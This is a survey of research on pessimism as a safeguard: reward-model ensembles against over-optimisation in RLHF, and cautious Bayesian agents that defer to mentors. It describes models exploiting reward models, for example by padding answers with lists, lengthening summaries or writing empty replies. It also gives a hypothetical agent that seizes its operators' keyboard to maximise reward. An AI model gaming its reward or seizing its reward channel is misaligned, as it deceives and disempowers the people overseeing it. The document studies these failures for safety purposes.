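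Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01, which did not notably lower the gold score. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation required a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably.

Pessimism did not visibly reduce usefulness in these tests. With the largest reward models, noisy labels and PPO, the variance rule's responses beat those from single reward models 63.1 per cent of the time, compared with 56.2 per cent for the mean.

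Eisenstein and colleagues found that pessimism slightly reduced usefulness when they used human preference data. They also built ensembles of five, but gave each member its own pretraining run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The table shows best-of-N results for their largest ensembles, with N = 64 for summaries and 32 for assistant replies. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which a still larger reward model preferred the selected response to one from the original language model.

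| | Summaries | Assistant replies |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Mean of five | 90.0 | 81.6 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5 | 79.7 |
| Lowest of five | 88.3 | 79.2 |

Using the lowest reward-model score instead of the mean reduced performance by 1.7 points on summaries and 2.4 on assistant replies, but it still did better than using a single reward model. With the smallest reward models, the lowest score did slightly better than the mean on summaries, 72.7 against 72.1. Pessimism beyond simple averaging therefore seems most useful when the reward models are small or their labels are noisy.

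Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did not reliably give more protection under RLHF than using the mean alone. When Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models on assistant replies, the larger model's score fell from 1.75 to 1.22 for the mean, and from 1.70 to 0.64 for the mean minus the standard deviation. Using a single reward model did worse than either, with the score falling from 1.03 to −0.35.

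### Errors that every member shares

If all five reward models in the ensemble overrate lists by one point, a response with a list gains one point under every rule, whatever the value of λ. The uncertainty set then doesn't contain the true model, and the lowest score is not a lower bound on quality. An ensemble can therefore be too cautious about harmless disagreements and still miss an error that all its members share.

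Eisenstein and colleagues found several such errors when they trained language models with the mean rule. About 8 per cent of the assistant replies in the human data were lists, but after RLHF roughly 50 per cent of the models' replies were. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Training had greatly amplified a slight preference in the human data for longer summaries and for copying.

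Ensembles do somewhat better when their members are more varied. For summaries, the ensemble with separate pretraining runs won 90.0 per cent of comparisons, compared with 87.3 per cent for the ensemble with a shared one. But separate pretraining takes a lot of compute, and later work has mostly looked for ways to use less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reproduced the rise and fall of the gold score under PPO, then found that one network with three scoring heads did about as well as three separate reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other ways to reduce compute, such as training small add-on modules or averaging the parameters of several models. Ensemble members that share most of a network probably also have more errors in common.

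### Pessimism at inference time

Best-of-N sampling has only one setting. A larger N makes it more likely that the sample contains an excellent response, but also that it contains a bad one with a mistakenly high score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separate these effects with a method called InferenceTimePessimism. It aims to give each response the probability

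original probability × max(0, (score − c) / β)

where c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β sets the amount of pessimism. A higher score raises a response's probability only in proportion, so a very rare response can't take over unless β is tiny.

For example, suppose 90 per cent of a model's responses are ordinary and 9.9 per cent are good, and the reward model correctly scores them at 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The remaining 0.1 per cent are worthless, but the reward model scores them at 1.

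| | Ordinary | Good | Worthless | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.44 |
| Best of 50 | 0.5% | 94.6% | 4.9% | 0.76 |
| Best of 8,192 | 0% | 0.03% | 99.97% | 0.00 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.02 | 0% | 98% | 2% | 0.78 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.5 | 82.8% | 17.0% | 0.2% | 0.47 |

At β = 0.02, pessimism does slightly better than a well-chosen N. At β = 0.5, it gives up most of the possible improvement and behaves much like the original model.

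Huang and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the loss compared with a better policy is at most

ε√C + βC + ε²/β

where ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the original model's responses, and C is larger when the original model rarely produces what the better policy would. The middle term is the cost of too much pessimism and the last term is the cost of too little. They balance at β = ε/√C, but a developer usually knows neither ε nor C and has to find β by testing.

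The researchers tested the method on school mathematics, harder mathematics, and a set of mathematics and chemistry questions. With the language model Phi-3-Mini and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-8,192 sampling lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6 per cent relative to the original model. Pessimism raised it by 0.9 per cent, which is within the margin of error. Pessimism did better in eight of the 12 combinations of task and reward model and worse in four, but many of the differences in both directions were too small to be significant. Its largest shortfall was 0.9 percentage points.

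The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because the researchers used the best β for their method but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. Their theory suggests that best-of-N with a well-chosen N should do nearly as well on tasks like these, where each answer is either right or wrong.

### Training a pessimistic reward model

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the pessimism into the reward model itself. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and adjusts it to minimise

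(average score of best-of-n responses − average score of reference responses) + β × prediction error on the human comparisons

The first part lowers the scores of the responses that the reward model currently scores highest, while the second keeps the model consistent with the data. Michael Cohen's adversary does something similar with models of the world. A larger β here means less pessimism, the reverse of its effect in InferenceTimePessimism. Xu and colleagues took β = 10 from earlier work.

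In the experiments, language models with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise posts, and a larger language model judged their summaries against ones written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained models won after PPO.

| | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0 | 40.8 |

Without any safeguard, the language model exploited the reward model and won only 7.2 per cent of comparisons. Either safeguard alone raised its win rate to about 40 per cent. With both, it won 36.0 per cent, which suggests that adding the second safeguard lowered the win rate by 4 to 5 points without adding useful protection. Xu and colleagues repeated the two single-safeguard runs with another random seed and got similar results, but they report no repeat of the run with both.

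Coste and colleagues had found that a small KL penalty improved a pessimistic ensemble without notable drawbacks. The two results are compatible, since Coste and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 and Xu and colleagues used 0.05, though differences in reward scale make the weights hard to compare. Pessimistic ensembles under PPO still needed some extra protection, but the PET reward model apparently didn't.

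In direct comparisons between PET without a KL penalty and the ordinary model with a KL penalty, a judge preferred PET's summaries 57.2 per cent of the time. With best-of-n sampling at n = 64, PET also raised the win rate against human summaries from 32.0 to 39.2 per cent. These tests used one value of β, so they don't show how quickly quality would fall if the reward model became more pessimistic.

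### Timid, silent or merely slower?

In these researchers' measurements, pessimism mostly reduced how much the language model improved. A KL penalty and a high β in InferenceTimePessimism both pull the model back towards its original behaviour. In the extreme, the developer gets the original model back, which refuses as often as it did before. When Eisenstein and colleagues tested assistant replies with their largest mean ensemble, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the evaluator's score from 2.65 to 0.76, a much greater loss than they found from switching between ensemble rules.

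The lowest-score rule could lead to bland answers or refusals in a different way, because it favours responses that no reward model scores badly, like the plain answer in the five-model example. If the models agree that a polite refusal is acceptable but disagree about detailed answers, the rule may select the refusal. The main results of these experiments don't include refusal rates, and a win rate can't show whether a losing response was wrong, vague or a refusal.

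A few sample outputs give weak evidence that pessimism does not make language models timid. Coste and colleagues print answers to a question about the airport nearest to Seattle. After PPO with a single reward model, the language model repeated several times that the airport was a major hub. With the lowest-score rule, it gave a long answer that mentioned car rental and currency exchange and put the airport 43 miles away. With the variance penalty, it said about 70 miles. The true distance from the city centre is less than 15 miles, so both answers were confidently wrong rather than timid.

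Eisenstein and colleagues did find shorter and vaguer output in one task, where they rewarded summaries for being consistent with the source text. The language model learned to write less and leave out numbers, so that less could be wrong. But this also happened under the mean rule and with single reward models, so pessimism wasn't the cause.

A developer could test whether pessimism itself makes answers overcautious by keeping the same reward models, changing only the rule for combining their scores, and counting refusals and specific claims in responses to harmless questions. Prompts that the original model already answers well would be the most informative, because any new refusals there would be a clear loss.

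## Can a pessimistic Bayesian agent be safe and still match its mentor?

Unlike an agent that learns only from fixed data, Cohen and Hutter's agent can sometimes find out whether the actions it avoids are really bad, because it keeps learning while it works and has a mentor who chooses some of its actions. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, that it asks for help less and less often, and that it probably won't cause a given event to happen for the first time. But the last guarantee may require the agent to plan around models it considers almost impossible.

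### How the agent chooses an action

The agent doesn't assume its environment is an MDP, so what happens next may depend on the entire history. It starts with a list of world models and a list of mentor models, which are policies the mentor might be following. Both lists can be infinite, and every model on them has a positive prior probability. The agent multiplies each discounted return by 1 − γ, so values lie between 0 and 1, as rewards do.

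At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It updates the posterior of each world model according to how well the model predicted the observations and rewards so far. It updates the mentor models in the same way, but only from steps on which the mentor chose the action.
2. It finds the maximin policy over its uncertainty set, the most probable world models with a total posterior above β. Call that policy's worst-case value Y.
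3. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its posteriors, and calculates the value X of following that mentor model in that world model.
4. It draws a positive random number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

Cohen and Hutter suggest, for example, drawing Z uniformly from the range 0 to 2. If the mentor's sampled value, X, is 0.3 higher than the agent's worst-case value, Y, the agent then defers 15 per cent of the time. Z can be arbitrarily small, so the agent may defer even when X is only slightly higher than Y. X can't exceed 1, so the agent defers at most half the time unless Y is 0.

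This rule can free the agent from the learning trap. In the act-or-wait problem with β at 0.99, the agent waits and Y is 0.2. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to a mentor who always acts and one who always waits. X exceeds Y only if the agent draws model A and the acting mentor, which happens with probability 0.99 × 0.5. X is then 1, and Z is small enough to trigger deferral 40 per cent of the time, so the agent defers on about 20 per cent of steps. If the mentor acts and receives a reward of 1, this rules out model B, and the agent acts by itself from then on.

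If the mentor waits instead, the agent concludes that the mentor always waits, so it never defers again and waits forever. It matches its mentor but earns a fifth of what it could.

### Matching the mentor in the long run

The performance results assume that the true environment is on the list of world models, that the mentor's real policy is on the list of mentor models, and that the true rewards always stay above some fixed positive number. The third assumption ensures that Y is 0 only a finite number of times. In a post announcing the work, Cohen noted that violating this assumption would affect only the performance results, not the safety result.

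Under these assumptions, Cohen and Hutter prove that two things happen with probability 1:

- Any shortfall between the value of the agent's own policy and the value of the mentor's policy shrinks to zero. The agent may also do better than the mentor.
- The probability of deferring falls to zero.

The proof starts from the fact that, as a Bayesian agent learns, a wrong model either loses its posterior probability or comes to predict correctly what happens under the agent's policy. The models in the agent's set therefore end up making correct predictions about that policy, and Y approaches the policy's true value.

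Suppose the mentor could always do better than the agent by some fixed amount. X would keep exceeding Y, so the agent would keep deferring and learn what the mentor's policy earns. That policy would then have a higher value than the agent's own under every model in the set, so the maximin rule would have selected it, which contradicts the assumption that the agent does worse. The argument would fail only if the mentor's advantage always came later than the agent had tested, but discounting makes such distant rewards almost worthless.

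Both results hold for any β between 0 and 1, so even an extremely pessimistic agent eventually matches its mentor. But the agent only has to do as well as the mentor could from the agent's current situation, even if an early mistake has already destroyed most of the available reward.

A deferral probability that falls to zero also doesn't imply a finite number of requests. If the probability at step t were 1/√t, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would never stop asking. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, posted as a comment under Cohen's post, Rohin Shah wrote that the agent queries its mentor "finitely many times", but Cohen and Hutter prove this only for the requests it makes because Y is 0.

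### Why the agent is unlikely to be the first

The safety theorem concerns events that happen as soon as someone takes a certain action in a certain situation, such as pressing a red button. It relies on the pessimistic copy of the true model, which predicts zero reward forever once the event E happens. As in the learning trap, the agent won't cause E while the copy's posterior is at least 1 − β. Two more steps complete the proof:

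1. The copy must be on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter let the list contain every model that a program can run within some limit on time and memory. The copy runs the true model and also checks at each step whether E has happened, so the theorem covers any event that a program can check cheaply enough.
2. The copy must keep enough weight. Until E happens, its posterior is a fixed fraction c_E of the true model's, which is unlikely to fall far, because that takes a run of luck that makes wrong models look better. The reciprocal of the true model's posterior behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who can't go into debt has at most one chance in 100 of ever multiplying a stake by 100, so the true model has at most one chance in 100 of ever losing 99 per cent of its prior weight.

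If w(μ) is the true model's prior, the result is

probability that the agent is the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

The product c_E × w(μ) is the prior of the copy. The bound applies to the agent's whole lifetime, starting with its first action. The designer needs only an upper limit on how hard E is to check, and doesn't have to describe E or even think of it.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes an action that its mentor would never take, as long as a program can check with little computation whether the mentor would ever take it.

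The protection against E ends once E has happened. If a positive reward follows, that reward rules out the copy, and the agent may then cause E itself. A mentor can use this to show the agent that a harmless new action is safe. But the protection against a dangerous action also ends if that action happens to go well the first time.

### How close to 1 must β be?

Suppose the copy has a prior of one in a million. At β = 0.99, the bound is 0.01 / 0.000001 = 10,000, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. To lower the bound to 1 per cent, 1 − β must be at most 0.01 × 0.000001 = 10⁻⁸, so β must be at least 0.99999999. The copy can then lose 99 per cent of its prior weight before it could leave the set.

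A prior of one in a million may be generous. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a prior that halves with every extra bit in a model's program, so a model with a prior of one in a million has a program of about 20 bits, less than it takes to store three letters of text. A 1,000-bit program would have a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and 1 − β would have to be at most about 10⁻³⁰³.

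Cohen and Hutter point out that experience can ease this requirement. The mentor first chooses every action for a while, and the agent only updates its posterior. The final posterior then serves as the new prior. If E hasn't happened, c_E is unchanged, so the copy gains weight along with the true model. The table assumes c_E is 0.01.

| Weight of the true model | Weight of the copy | Largest 1 − β for a 1 per cent bound |
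|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

Raising the true model's weight from one in 10,000 to one half lets the designer lower β from 0.99999999 to 0.99995. If every observation were twice as probable under the true model as under each of its rivals, 14 observations would be enough to raise the weight that far. But some rivals agree with the true model about everything the mentor does, so their weights never fall relative to the true model's. These rivals include the pessimistic copies for all the other events that haven't happened yet.

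Experience can't increase c_E. Even if the true model had almost the entire posterior, 1 − β could be no more than about a hundredth of c_E. If an event is so complicated that c_E is one in a million, β must stay at or above about 0.99999999, however long the mentor remains in charge. This is why Cohen warns that more complicated events need a higher β.

The same β protects against many events at once. The weights of all the copies rise and fall with the true model's, so the 1 per cent bound covers every event whose copy has a prior of at least one in a million.

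### The coin-flip example

Cohen and Hutter found a counterexample to the idea that an agent with β close to 1 would become indistinguishable from its mentor. The agent can choose heads, for a reward of 1, or tails, for a reward of 0.5. The mentor flips a fair coin and gets an average reward of 0.75. Whatever β is, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half. Because the mentor takes both actions, the agent can take them in different proportions without doing anything the mentor would never do.

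The guaranteed improvement is small. At γ = 0.9, the proof guarantees that at least 51 per cent of the agent's choices are heads, for an average reward of about 0.755. Always choosing heads would earn 1. The agent may do much better than this, but with a high enough β it probably wouldn't choose heads every time. A run of 100 heads is a simple event, and the chance of a fair coin landing heads 100 times in a row is about one in 10³⁰. A very pessimistic agent would probably choose tails at some point to avoid completing the run. This would reduce the average reward only slightly, since one tail in every 100 choices still leaves it at 0.995.

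The example also reveals a gap in the safety theorem. Suppose an observer is trying to decide whether the choices come from a fair coin or one slightly biased towards heads. Let E be the event that the observer becomes 99 per cent sure of the bias. If the mentor made every choice, E would probably never happen. Cohen and Hutter note that with the agent in charge, E happens with probability 1. Yet their theorem implies that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause E.

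Both results can be true only if the mentor usually makes the decisive flip, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to certainty. The theorem attributes an event to whoever takes the last action. A mentor who would never cause a catastrophe alone might therefore cause one from a position that the agent has created. Ebtekar and Cohen raise this problem for their own agent, whose safety depends on mentors never causing a bad event, even from situations that other policies have created.

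Cohen's partial answer is that "taking an action that will eventually cause E with at least a certain probability" is also an event, which happens when the action is taken. The theorem therefore covers it if a program can check for it with little enough computation. But predicting an action's eventual effects is usually harder than noticing that E has happened, so the designer may need a larger class of models and a higher β.

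### What stands between the theorems and a working agent

The performance results don't limit how long the agent can take to match its mentor. An agent could defer to its mentor or do worse than it for the first billion steps and still satisfy them. Ebtekar and Cohen credit the 2020 paper with showing that, with a prior over all computable models, an agent's confidence that no future reward will ever be negative can grow more slowly than any computable function. Their own agent, which also defers to mentors, does have a proven rate.

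The 2020 agent also needs far too much computation. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that plans by listing every possible history up to a fixed horizon. At γ = 0.9, with an allowed error of 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps, which gives about 5 × 10³⁹ histories even with two actions, two observations and two rewards.

The algorithm is also more pessimistic than the agent's definition, which uses a single worst-case model for the whole policy. The algorithm picks the worst model again at every step of the plan, so it can combine bad predictions from models that contradict each other, as the rectangular adversary does in the boat example. This can make Y too low, which makes the agent defer more often.

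In his doctoral thesis, *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) acknowledges that his pessimistic agents need more efficient ways to measure uncertainty. He developed a faster version of one statistical method for this, Gaussian process regression, but this is still far from a posterior over models of the whole world.

The problem is harder because the proof assumes that the true model is on the agent's list. That assumption is fairly safe if the list contains all computable models, but the agent can't handle such a list in practice. A short list is manageable but probably omits the true model, and the proof needs a copy of that model. Lengthening the list also spreads the prior more thinly, which tends to lower the copy's prior and push the required β closer to 1.

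### Would a safe agent be useful?

Cohen himself wasn't sure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism "where we could be confident it is safe". He expected a more pessimistic agent to need more observations before it started acting and to be less likely to outperform people, though he hadn't tried to prove the second point. He also worried that researchers might never find a practical approximation that kept the safety results.

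Matching the mentor alone wouldn't make the agent worthwhile, because a program that simply imitated the mentor could probably do that too. Cohen and Hutter therefore argue informally that a 99 per cent pessimist, an agent with β at 0.99, could outperform people. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to exploit patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, given what those people have seen, and they expect the agent to exploit such patterns.

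They also expect an agent with almost no pessimism to outperform people on most tasks, and more pessimistic agents to keep a modest advantage unless performance drops suddenly as β rises. Such a drop occurs in the act-or-wait problem when β reaches 0.99.

A bigger difficulty is that the argument for usefulness uses β = 0.99, and at that value the safety theorem gives no guarantee about an event whose copy has a prior of one in a million. The usefulness argument and the safety proof therefore apply to different agents.

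The gap matters less where the agent can gather evidence. Suppose a pattern starts at even odds and each observation doubles the odds that it is real. Seven observations make it more than 99 per cent likely, and 27 make it more than 99.999999 per cent likely, so the stricter agent needs only about four times as much evidence. But no amount of ordinary experience can rule out a pessimistic copy. A very high β may therefore reduce performance only slightly in familiar situations while still preventing the agent from trying anything new. Such an agent could outperform its mentor by making better use of familiar actions, as in the coin-flip example.

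Cohen also thinks a much lower β might prevent some disasters in practice. Suppose operators reward an agent by typing numbers on a keyboard. Under one model, with a posterior of 0.05, reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. Under another, with a posterior of 0.95, it depends only on which keys someone presses, so the agent could get the maximum reward by seizing the keyboard. Honest work earns 0.8 under both models, while seizing the keyboard earns 0 under the first and 1 under the second. An agent that maximises expected reward seizes the keyboard, because its expected reward is then 0.95. A pessimistic agent with β at 0.95 or more keeps both models in its set and does the honest work.

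This choice has the same structure as the act-or-wait problem, and the agent again gives up expected reward. Here the designer welcomes that loss, because the reward is a poor measure of what the operators want. Cohen and Hutter stress that this argument is informal and that reassuring arguments deserve more scrutiny than worrying ones. The argument also works only if the agent gives enough weight to the model in which the operators' satisfaction matters.

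In his opinion on Cohen's post, Shah was sympathetic to the general idea and called it an underrated point that avoiding existential catastrophe only requires AI systems not to do "crazy high-impact things in new situations". He compared the agent with Inverse Reward Design, a method in which a robot becomes uncertain about the reward when it meets unfamiliar terrain, such as lava. The expected reward of crossing the lava is still 0, so the robot must be somewhat risk-averse to avoid it.

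He had the same reservation about pessimism as about impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Neither method includes information about what people value, and he doubted that such a method could rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. He added that, at a safe β, the agent might always defer. Taken literally, that contradicts the theorem that deferral becomes rare, but the theorem allows the agent to defer for so long that its owners would see no difference.

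Pessimism also blocks beneficial new things, such as a new treatment that works. Ebtekar and Cohen admit that their agent can't reach an outcome that requires superhuman performance if its mentors could never reach that outcome. More adventurous mentors would help, but someone would have to show that those mentors are safe.

Armstrong (2020), in *"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?*, objected that designers have no principled way to set the level of pessimism, since the best level may differ between possible worlds. In his example, an AI finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons, and what it should do depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

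A sufficiently pessimistic agent that had never seen anyone press the button would leave it alone, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. If its models also predicted disaster from not pressing it, every option would have a worst-case value of 0 and the agent would defer to the mentor. The outcome would then depend on whether the mentor knew what the button did and could answer in time.

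## How often must a cautious agent ask for help?

Cohen and Hutter proved that their agent asks its mentor for help less and less often, but they did not prove how quickly the requests decline. In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen described a simpler agent, Golden Handcuffs, whose requests decline at a known rate. Other researchers have proved rates for other deferral rules. The number of requests depends heavily on what triggers them and on what the agent can assume about its environment and its mentor.

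### How Golden Handcuffs works

The true environment gives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes models in which the reward can drop to −L, where L is a large number the designer picks. As ordinary rewards accumulate, the agent becomes confident that they will continue in familiar situations. In a new situation it can't rule out −L, and because rewards never exceed 1, it has little to gain by taking the risk.

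Unlike a maximin agent, this agent maximises expected value, so its choice depends on both the probability of disaster and the size of the gain. Suppose L is 2^20, or about a million, and a familiar action gives a reward of 0.8 at every step. A new action would give 1 at every step, unless it leads to disaster, which gives −L at every step forever. The agent tries the new action only if it believes the probability of disaster is below 0.2/(L + 1), or about one in five million.

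At every step, the agent does the following:

1. If a mentor is partway through a rollout, which is an unbroken run of mentor actions, the mentor chooses the action.
2. Otherwise the agent predicts the value of its own best policy, on a scale from −L to 1. If the prediction is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action for this step.
3. Whatever the prediction, the agent starts a new rollout with a small probability η(t). It picks a mentor at random, who then acts for H(t) steps.
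4. If no mentor has taken over, the agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

If L is 2^20, a chance of about two in a million of receiving −L forever lowers the predicted value to −1, even if every other outcome is perfect. The agent usually avoids a risky new action without asking for help, because a familiar action has a higher predicted value. It hands over control for safety when even its best option has a predicted value that low, for example just after something unprecedented has happened.

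The agent never explores by itself, so without the random rollouts it might never discover that a mentor knows a better strategy.

### What the theorems guarantee

The performance theorem concerns the agent's shortfall, which is how much more the best mentor would earn from the agent's current situation than the agent will. If true rewards are never negative and the true environment is in the agent's prior, then

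expected sum of squared shortfalls over T steps ≤ a constant × T^(2/3) × ln T

The right-hand side grows more slowly than T, so the average squared shortfall falls to zero. As with Cohen and Hutter's agent, the comparison leaves out any damage from earlier mistakes.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that does so, and let C be a constant that depends on the programming language. If

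L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

then the agent's own policy never causes E before a mentor has caused it. The proof again uses pessimistic copies, which here switch to −L forever once E happens. They keep a share of the posterior that depends on K(E), and a large enough L turns even a tiny share into a predicted value of −1.

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee could fail with some probability and became weaker as the true model's prior fell. Ebtekar and Cohen's new guarantee has neither drawback, and it can require more than one precedent. They prove that the agent's own policy can cause E for the nth time only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² is greater than L / 2^(K(E) + C). If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must cause the event 36 times before the agent can. This protects people from a dangerous action that happened to go well once, but mentors must also demonstrate a useful new action dozens of times.

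### How much of the mentor's time does exploration take?

Ebtekar and Cohen prove their result for this schedule:

H(t) = ln t / (6(1 − γ)) and η(t) = t^(−1/3)

The paper doesn't calculate the mentor's workload, so the figures below are arithmetic from its formulas. Between rollouts, the agent acts for an average of about 1/η steps, so the mentor's share of the steps is about H / (H + 1/η). The table uses γ = 0.99.

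| Step | Elapsed time at one step per second | Rollout length | Agent's steps between rollouts | Mentor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 17 minutes | 115 | 10 | 92% |
| 10⁶ | 12 days | 230 | 100 | 70% |
| 10⁹ | 32 years | 345 | 1,000 | 26% |
| 10¹² | 32,000 years | 461 | 10,000 | 4% |

After 12 days, human mentors would be working about 17 hours in every 24. After 32 years, they would still be working about six.

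The mentor's workload depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Near step 10⁶, the mentor's share is about 19 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 96 per cent at γ = 0.999. A far-sighted agent needs longer rollouts because a mentor's strategy may take a long time to produce rewards.

Rarer rollouts would save the mentor's time but slow learning. In the proof, the loss from rollouts grows roughly as T × η, while the loss from learning too slowly grows as 1/η². The two balance when η is about T^(−1/3), which is the published schedule. A designer who cared more about the mentor's time could choose a lower rate and accept a weaker performance guarantee.

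### How many safety handovers could there be?

For handovers that a low predicted value triggers, the bound is

expected number of safety handovers ≤ L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w_μ)

where w_μ is the prior probability of the true environment. With L = 2^20, γ = 0.99 and w_μ = 2^−100, this comes to about 7 billion (again, this is arithmetic from the formula). At one per second, 7 billion handovers would take about 230 years.

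This is an upper limit, not a forecast. When the agent predicts a negative reward that doesn't arrive, the models behind the prediction lose weight, so the chances it assigns to these false alarms can add up to only a limited total over its lifetime. A handover can happen when the discounted chance of a negative reward is as low as 1/L, so the bound allows for billions of handovers, each at a chance of about one in a million. If the chance were one in 100 each time, the same total would allow at most about 700,000 handovers.

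Still, the formula shows that the bound depends much more on how hard E is to describe than on how hard the true environment is to describe. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the theorem requires, and so doubles the bound. If the true environment's description grew from 100 bits to 1,000, the bound would grow only tenfold. An L of 2^20 covers only events for which K(E) + C is at most 20, and C alone could be that large.

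A large L also weakens the performance guarantee, because the constant in that theorem grows with L². With the same numbers and a single mentor, the bound on the sum of squared shortfalls stays above T until about step 3 × 10⁴³. Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the bound is trivial until then, though the agent might learn far sooner.

### Asking before an action that might be unsafe

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) studied an agent that asks an advisor only when it isn't sure that its intended action is safe. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. At regular intervals, it samples a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the other hypotheses it hasn't ruled out. It delegates the choice to the advisor if, under any of them, the advisor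 would never take that action.

Kosoy assumes the advisor never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and takes the best long-term action with probability above some minimum ε. The first assumption lets the agent escape the learning trap, because a single demonstration shows an action is safe. The second lets the agent stop waiting for a demonstration. If ε is 0.05 and the advisor has acted 90 times in the same state without taking a particular action, the odds that it is the best one have fallen by a factor of about 100.

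The agent can outperform its advisor because it learns from the advisor which actions are safe and from its own experience which ones yield high reward. It can approach the best possible reward even if the advisor acts well only 5 per cent of the time.

The bound on the number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so lengthening the horizon from 10,000 steps to 100 million raises it only tenfold. The bound grows much faster with the number of hypotheses, and going from 10 hypotheses to 100 multiplies it by about 53. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the designer has to set the algorithm's parameters for one particular horizon in advance.

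### Asking when plausible models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that tries only to act as its mentor would. It keeps a posterior over models of the mentor and considers only the most probable ones, with a parameter α that sets how many. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually sum to less than 1, and the agent asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

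For example, suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The minimums are 0.5 and 0.1, so the agent takes the first action on 50 per cent of steps, takes the second on 10 per cent, and asks for help on the remaining 40 per cent. If the models agreed, it would never ask, even if they all assigned equal probability to each of the mentor's actions.

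Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if the true mentor model is on the list, the cubes of the agent's request probabilities have a finite expected sum. The agent may still keep asking for help forever, but the number of requests over T steps can't grow faster than about T^(2/3).

They also tested the agent on a simulated travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants a particular mix and leaves if the recommendations clearly depart from it. The agent had about half a million possible models of the employee. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. A client needs a recommendation on about three steps in eight, so the employee had to make about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

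If every model starts with equal weight, the theorem's limit on the sum of cubes for this problem is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The actual sum can't exceed 32,768, the number of steps. This is one small simulation in which the true model was on the list, but it shows that a worst-case bound can be far above what happens. That is a reason not to read the 7 billion handovers as a prediction.

The safety theorems have similar gaps. One limits the probability of any bad event that would have been unlikely with the mentor in charge. With 100 steps, two actions, a prior of one half on the true model and α at 0.05, this limit falls below 1 only for events that the mentor would cause with probability below about 10^−900. In practice, the theorem protects against things the mentor would never do, but gives little assurance about rare events.

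An imitator can't do better than its mentor except by luck. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes using this imitator to restrain a reward-maximising agent. As with language models, a KL penalty keeps the agent close to a trusted policy. The trusted policy is usually an ordinary predictive model of human behaviour. Such a model hasn't seen enough to rule out actions that people would never take, so it gives them some probability, and the agent can exploit them.

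The problem appeared in an experiment where a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Within a fairly tight KL limit, the model learned to write almost nothing, so that the student wrote nothing either. Another language model preferred the original teacher to the trained one 85 per cent of the time under the tighter of two limits and 89 per cent under the looser one.

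The pessimistic imitator gives zero probability to any action that even one of its top models rules out. If the true mentor model stays among them, the KL limit stops the agent from taking any action that the mentor would never take. Sometimes this leaves no permitted action, and the agent has to refuse or ask for help. Cohen and colleagues cite the imitator's limit on help requests as encouraging, but the proof covers only imitation, without a reward to maximise. They couldn't test the proposal because nobody knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently.

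### Asking in unfamiliar situations

An agent can also ask whenever its situation is unlike any it has asked about before. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes each situation by numerical features and assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. The agent learns a policy by occasionally asking the mentor at random. Before taking the action its policy recommends, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds none, it asks for help.

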